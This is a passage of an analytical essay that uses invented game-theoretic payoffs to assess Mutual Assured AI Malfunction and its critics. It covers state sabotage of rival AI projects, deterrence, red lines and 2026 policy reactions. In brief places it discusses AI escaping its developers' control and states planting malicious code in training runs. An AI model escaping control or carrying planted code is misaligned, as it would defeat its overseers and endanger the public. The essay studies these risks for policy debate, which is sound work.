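An invented game shows how much results like these depend on the payoffs. Each state grows by 10 if neither sabotages the other. Sabotage takes 1 from the saboteur's payoff and 6 from the rival's growth. Each state also values every point of lead over its rival as much as half a point of growth.

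| Own choice | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 1.5 |
| Sabotage | 11.5 | 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma only because we assume that the states care so much about being ahead. If they valued a point of lead at less than a fifth of a point of growth, neither would sabotage the other.

Now suppose that a state that sabotages a cooperating rival also gains a wonder weapon, which raises its own payoff by 5 and lowers the rival's by 5. Its payoff when only it sabotages is then 16.5, and its gain from abandoning cooperation rises from 1.5 to 6.5. Even states that do not care about their relative position would sabotage.

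Repetition often helps cooperation when a game has no known end, because a state that sabotages in one round can expect retaliation in the next. Suppose there is always a 90% chance of another round. Permanent cooperation is then worth 100 to each state, while sabotaging once and facing mutual sabotage from then on is worth only 38.5, or 43.5 with the wonder weapon.

Repetition stops helping if one act of sabotage is too likely to put the rival permanently out of the contest, since the rival can then no longer retaliate. In the invented game, cooperation breaks down when this chance is above 80%, or above 47% with the wonder weapon. Cooperation also breaks down if both states know which round will be the last. Neither has reason to cooperate in that round, so neither can reward cooperation in the one before, and so on back to the first round.

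RAND's earlier prisoner's dilemma model also shows that repetition can help. In that model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if AGI arrives while either is accelerating. If x is a cautious country's chance of beating an accelerating one, the single game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

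With invented values of A = 100, B = 30, x = 0.25 and c = 10, the left side is 17.5, so both countries accelerate. Now suppose the game repeats until AGI arrives, and that if one country accelerates, both do so from then on. If profits before AGI arrives are the same at either speed, this threat of retaliation keeps mutual caution stable only if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 57%.

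Fear of being struck first can add to a state's temptation to strike. Suppose peace is worth 10 to a state, striking first is worth 6, and being struck is worth −4. The state prefers peace, but it should strike first if it thinks the chance of being struck if it waits is above about 29%. If a rival's wonder weapon lowered the value of being struck to −20, that threshold would fall to about 13%. Each state knows that the other is making the same calculation, so each one's suspicion can increase the other's.

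Whether shared risks lead to cooperation depends on how each state's sabotage contributes to them. If, in the table's example, each state's sabotage policy adds an expected loss of k for both states, then each does better by cooperating when k is above 1.5, whatever its rival does. With the wonder weapon, k must be above 6.5. But if one saboteur is enough to create the whole risk, a state whose rival is already sabotaging gains nothing by refraining, so mutual sabotage remains stable alongside mutual cooperation.

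The game is then a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* draws the same contrast between using nuclear weapons and building them. Root's mutual sabotage result is therefore best read as following from particular assumptions about what states gain, not as a forecast.

### When the two sides disagree about q

In a model where everyone knows q, a sufficient threat of sabotage is never carried out, because the developer sees that trying is not worthwhile and holds back. In reality, the developer decides based on what it believes q to be. Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

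A modest disagreement is enough to cause an attack. Suppose the threatening state correctly puts the probabilities of detection, will to strike and success at 0.9 each, while the developer puts them at 0.8. The developer then thinks q is 0.51 and expects to gain 13 by trying, but it will actually lose 19 on average. The threatening state will have to choose between a costly strike and letting its rival succeed. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument for deterrence into similar steps. The last step is that the United States backs down, which depends on American beliefs rather than Chinese ones.

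Successful deterrence also gives neither side a chance to correct its mistakes, because until someone tries, neither learns how quickly rivals would notice or whether their attack would work. Suppose the developer's estimate of q is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.15. If the true q is 0.73 and the threshold is 0.6, the developer will wrongly decide to try about one time in five. If three states make such estimates independently, there is a 48% chance that at least one will try.

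A harsher punishment leaves more room for error. With P = 200, the threshold falls to 0.3, or 0.43 if rivals mistakenly strike restrained states 20% of the time. The developer then wrongly decides to try about 2% of the time. However, harsher punishment also invites severe retaliation. If the developer thinks K could be anything from 0 to 200, it expects a strike only 45% of the time, q falls to 0.36, and the threat fails.

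The threatening state could try to correct the developer's beliefs, but a state that was bluffing would make the same claims. It could prove its ability by revealing how it would break into the project, but the developer would then fix the vulnerability. A small demonstration attack would be more convincing, but it might start the conflict that the threat was meant to prevent.

Openness about AI progress might help, though researchers disagree about when. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states are likely to misjudge one another, and that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself the danger, because it leads competitors to neglect safety and security. Delaney expects shared knowledge of AI capabilities to reduce the risk of war on balance, but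 warns that a state may become more frightened as it learns more about its rival's progress. In the model, transparency supports deterrence by making timely detection more likely and mistaken strikes less likely. But it can also raise the threatening state's estimate of L, and a state that had been willing to wait may then attack.

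## The case of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the best-known proposal for restraining an AI race through threats of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) set it out in March 2025. They predicted that states will sabotage any rival that seems about to dominate the world with AI, whether or not anyone has planned for it. They recommended that governments agree in advance on how such sabotage would work, so that the threat of it discourages a race instead of starting a war.

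### What the proposal involves

Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. The AI might destroy everyone if the rival lost control, and a rival that kept control could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the proposal's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that a state in control of superintelligence might even overcome nuclear deterrence. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. A state would therefore have reason to attack even if it had no AI project of its own and no hope of winning the race.

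The proposal's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. A lead of a few months might then become too large to overcome.

The possible attacks escalate from covert acts, such as degrading a training run, to open cyber attacks, then physical attacks on data centres and their power supplies, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Oscar Delaney's list in the IAPS article also includes assassinations of leading researchers and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would damage electronics across the United States.

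Several measures are meant to keep sabotage from escalating. States would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres in remote places, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and would avoid attacking data centres that only serve consumers. They would also not heavily harden their projects against attack, and would allow inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version needs no new treaty, but that more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

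### Pre-emption instead of retaliation

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can devastate the other even after being attacked. A state that relies on nuclear deterrence threatens to retaliate, so it can wait until it is sure it has been attacked. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before its rival finishes its AI project, and it may lose the chance if it waits for certainty. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Mazarr objects that it reverses Cold War logic, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

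In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack crosses a clear red line, is easy to see coming and comes from a known attacker. The victim's weapons will survive it, and the victim's counterattack will almost certainly succeed. Nuclear weapons also do not escape their owners' control, and both sides understand the situation. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks a clear red line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding, and consider the other three uncertain.

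Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong standards for a threat that does not involve retaliation. This is a good answer to the points about attribution and surviving a first strike. But a state planning to pre-empt a rival still has to detect the danger in time and carry out a successful attack, and the rival has to understand what would provoke one.

The claim that MAIM does not need attribution is correct for denial, because a developer whose project is ruined by sabotage loses it whether or not the saboteur is identified. Anonymity can even make the threat more credible. In the earlier example, a 10% risk of general war raised the full cost of a strike to 110, more than the strike was worth. If secrecy cut the risk to 5%, the cost would fall to 60, and the state would attack.

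The rest of the proposal does depend on attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use small attacks to communicate "rising discomfort" and show that they are willing to go further. A state can still sabotage a project anonymously, but as with other hidden sabotage, the attack won't help it bargain if the victim doesn't know who attacked or why.

### Can rivals see the red line in time?

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons to doubt that states can follow each other's progress well enough. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count, but better algorithms may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also be too fast to follow, and work may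 be spread over many laboratories and sites. Finally, the spying needed to monitor a rival looks much like the spying needed to steal its technology, so it may increase tension.

A state with poor information might attack a rival that is stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or it might miss a new model design that puts the rival out of reach. Arnold argues that when missing a real breakthrough seems to be an existential risk, fear of missing one pushes each side to strike early.

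Suppose a strike costs 20, works 90% of the time, and prevents a loss of 100 if the rival is about to finish. The strike is worthwhile if the attacker thinks the chance that the rival is about to finish is above 22%. If the loss would be 1,000, the threshold falls to just over 2%, and nearly all strikes made on such thin evidence would hit projects that were not about to finish.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say the race itself would cause this problem even without MAIM. That is true of the spying and suspicion, but it is less convincing as a defence of their recommendation, because a government that has prepared attacks and announced that it may use them is more likely to act on a false alarm. The inspections would have to improve the government's information enough to offset that added risk.

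MIRI's critique, by David Abecassis, focuses on the red line. By the time AI systems are doing all the research, rivals have almost no time left to act. Before that, automation increases gradually, so a developer can proceed in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. Drawing the line at the capabilities needed for automated research would not solve the problem, because a model that is better at programming in general is probably better at AI research too. Even developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and further work after training can add abilities.

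Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, not days or weeks. Suppose it is equally likely to take one, three, six or twelve months, and that rivals need four months to notice and attack. They would then be fast enough only half the time. Even if they were 90% likely to go ahead with the attack and 90% likely to succeed, they would stop the project only 41% of the time, less than the 60% required in the deterrence example with a punishment of 50. If they could respond in two months, the figure would rise to 61%. Whether a recursion can serve as a red line therefore depends on both the speed of AI progress and the speed of government response.

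Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction also deny that deterrence requires a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws likewise rely on vague words such as "reasonable". States could start with vague warnings and make them clearer in regular talks.

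A vague red line works well when the other side has little to gain from approaching it. A country that leaves a rival's power grid alone gives up nothing in peacetime. But an AI company benefits from every additional piece of research it automates, so it will tend to move towards a vague line until something stops it. Talks would help, but the parties would still need a way to measure how much of the research was automated.

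MIRI argues that the plan for inspections is circular, because the threat of attack is meant to persuade states to accept inspections, but a state cannot credibly threaten to attack over something it cannot monitor. This may be too pessimistic. In the example above, a state attacks once it thinks a rival is 22% likely to be close to finishing, so it would attack a harmless rival that it thought was 30% likely to be. That rival would gain from admitting inspectors if they could tell a harmless project from a dangerous one. A threat based on poor information can therefore lead to better information, though it would put harmless projects at risk in the meantime.

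### Whether sabotage stops a project or only slows it

MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI projects instead of stopping them, partly because AI hardware is spread across sites and companies. It reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the United States and China commonly used covert sabotage against each other's projects, which continued more slowly. Abecassis had not yet encountered a scenario in which spying, cyber warfare or even missile strikes could halt AI development.

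These exercises are weak evidence about what sabotage can do, because the organisers and players have to decide how well each attack works. Abecassis also acknowledges that the sample is small. The exercises are somewhat better evidence about behaviour. Players who expected sabotage kept developing AI, which is closer to the mutual sabotage in Root's first game than to deterrence.

Sabotage that slows both sides can leave their relative chances of winning unchanged. In the earlier timing example, halving both sides' rates of finishing leaves the leader's chance of winning at 67% but doubles the average wait until one side finishes, from 16 months to 32. People who want more time for safety research might welcome the delay, even though the sabotage would not have deterred anyone, provided that developers do not cut their safety work to make up for lost time.

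Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage could do more than this, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is poor, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Delaney mentions that China could also insert malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the United States afraid to use its own models in military systems. A false claim would take almost no effort, but it would work only until the Americans had satisfied themselves that the models were sound.

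Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that either country could do enough damage. Mazarr, summarising their objections, writes that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is convincing if the aim is to destroy a country's whole AI industry. But the proposal is aimed at particular projects, and stopping one training run that needs a few very large sites would take far fewer strikes.

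Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Repeated attacks would slow a determined state, make it spend money on protection, and steer it away from the methods most likely to provoke its rivals. This is plausible, but it is a much lower standard than prevention. A state that is slowed and becomes more secretive might still bring about the outcome MAIM was meant to prevent.

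### Would states really attack?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. For MAIM to work, many leaders would have to come to see a large training run as something like an act of war. They would also have to be very confident that AI was about to bring dominance, and be willing to risk war because of that belief.

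Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job. Norms can also change. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres have since shown that states will attack such targets, though those strikes took place in a war that had already begun.

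Fear of retaliation is a bigger obstacle. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack. China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as evidence that vague warnings deter. If the threat deters attacks on critical infrastructure, it may also deter attacks on American AI, especially once the economy depends on that AI.

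*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about the day after a country develops AGI. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Officials who agree about the facts may therefore disagree about whether to act, and their rivals will find it hard to predict which view will win.

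Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack in ways that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will arise. The three probabilities are one researcher's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them, since 80% for each step would give 51%. The estimate is still a useful corrective to the idea that MAIM will arise by default, though it doesn't cover whether the arrangement would last for the years or decades that careful development might take.

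### Is losing the project a sufficient penalty?

Rehman and colleagues argue that even a credible threat might not deter, because a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it destroyed, and so might as well try. This corresponds to denial alone in the deterrence example, where rivals had to stop the project 90% of the time.

The objection is weaker if a state can hold back from superintelligence and still keep an ordinary AI industry. Suppose that industry is worth 30, and an attack on the state's data centres would destroy it along with the dangerous project. Rivals then need to stop the project 60% of the time rather than 90%. But under the proposal, attackers are also supposed to spare data centres that serve consumers. Such precise attacks are more humane and less likely to start a war, but if the state would keep its ordinary industry after one, it has less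 to lose, and rivals must stop the project 86% of the time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state which pressed on regardless would face escalating attacks and confirm its hostile intentions, so its rivals could justifiably consider "sober next steps". The penalty would then be larger than the loss of the project. But MIRI points out that this turns deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which carries a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation. MIRI accepts, though, that a high chance of failure might deter risk-averse leaders even when the average payoff favours trying.

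Mazarr adds that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might be able to prevent the attack. If so, the threat of attack gives a state that has already decided to race a reason to go faster and hide its progress.

### Does hardening count as provocation?

Under MAIM, each side's safety depends partly on the other side's projects remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden AI development in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and they treat a state that does so while refusing to negotiate as openly belligerent. Delaney concludes that supporters of MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level on RAND's security scale. Better access for foreign spies would reassure rivals, and effective cyber attacks would make missile strikes less necessary.

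Developers have other reasons to harden their projects, such as to protect them from criminals, terrorists and thieves. Suppose that 20% of states are secretly planning a bid for dominance and that all of these harden. If half of the peaceful states also harden, a state that hardens has a 33% chance of planning a bid. If nine in ten peaceful states harden, as might happen after more attacks like those on Amazon, the figure is 22%, barely above the original 20%. If only one in twenty does, it is 83%. So hardening would become good evidence of hostile intent only after most peaceful states had agreed to remain vulnerable.

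They may well refuse. Wildeford and Delaney describe an opposite strategy, in which the United States would harden its projects, conceal their progress and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. They admit this is risky, but think it is not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination, and it would keep an American victory possible. If both countries adopted it, each would know less about the other and have more to fear from it. The result would be the opaque, heavily defended race that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to avoid.

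A partial compromise is to protect the model's weights against theft while leaving the data centre exposed to attack. This would keep the technology from terrorists while still allowing rivals to stop the project. It is hard to achieve with computer security, because an intruder who can corrupt a training run can often copy files as well.

### Earlier red lines, restraint and resilience

MIRI would keep the threat but set the red line earlier. States would act against the manufacture of advanced chips, or against the concentration of computing power needed for frontier AI, long before any model could automate research. Factories and large data centres are much easier to monitor than a model's abilities. But acting this early would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

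An early red line may also be less credible. Suppose automated research would lead to a rival's dominance 80% of the time, and a very large data centre 20% of the time. With the same loss of 100 and a 90% success rate, an attack would be worth 72 against the research but only 18 against the data centre, which is less than its cost of 20. States would therefore need a cheaper way to enforce the early line, such as withholding chips. This may partly explain why states do not already threaten or sabotage each other's AI beyond using export controls, a question that MIRI raises.

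Mazarr rejects the threat altogether. Under his alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. Because neither would fully trust such a promise, each would also gather better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI infrastructure harder to attack. Dispersed and hardened data centres, which are suspect under MAIM, would be a source of stability under this arrangement.

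The disagreement is largely about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with progress much faster in some fields than in others, so no single moment gives one country absolute power. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to turn a small lead into a decisive one. If Mazarr is right, a state has little reason to risk war over any one step. He concedes that a single, profound threshold could change the situation, and a promise not to attack would then be hardest to keep.

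*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand the transition to AGI whatever course it takes. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race or to slow it. In the model, countermeasures reduce what a state loses when its rival finishes. If they cut that loss from 100 to 20, an attack would be worth only 18 and no longer justify its cost. Countermeasures would thus weaken the United States' motive for a preventive attack, while resilience would make an attack on the United States less likely to succeed.

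Neither restraint nor resilience does much to stop a rival from building an AI that escapes everyone's control. Mazarr includes work on alignment and control in his programme, but a country can do that work only on its own systems. People who mainly fear another country's dominance have good reason to prefer restraint and resilience to MAIM, but MIRI's early red lines address the danger of losing control more directly, if governments can be persuaded to enforce them.

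### Policy and reactions in 2026

Some of these ideas now appear in policy advice in Washington. In August 2026 CNAS recommended that the United States conduct an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The report, by Jacob Stokes, also recommends better tracking of AGI inputs and performance thresholds, and a diplomatic channel with China. According to the article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes describes military strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

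CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM counts stealing model weights as a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two sides. In a contest model, theft raises the thief's own output and leaves the victim's project intact, so it is not sabotage. A state that fears being left behind could use it as a less destructive substitute.

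Press coverage focused mostly on the strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presents the report as a call to begin preparing drills. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), describes the report as a proposal to attack Chinese data centres and says such talk pushes technological competition to the edge of war. It also quotes the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warned that attacking data centres because of how China might use them would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers.

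The article is an unofficial summary of China's stated position. Beijing wants AI to be centred on people and used for good, insists that humans keep control of military applications, and opposes dividing technology into rival blocs or turning it into a weapon. None of this amounts to accepting a regime of mutual sabotage. Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden moment of severe disadvantage. China may therefore be less inclined to attack American AI than MAIM predicts, and less likely to recognise an American threat as part of a system that protects both sides.

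观察者网 acknowledges that a think tank does not decide American policy, but argues that discussing strikes openly harms relations. An exercise could improve deterrence by shortening Washington's response time, which made a large difference in the timing example. It could also convince Beijing that an attack is coming and that it should hide or harden its AI projects. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which the governments could use to explain their actions.
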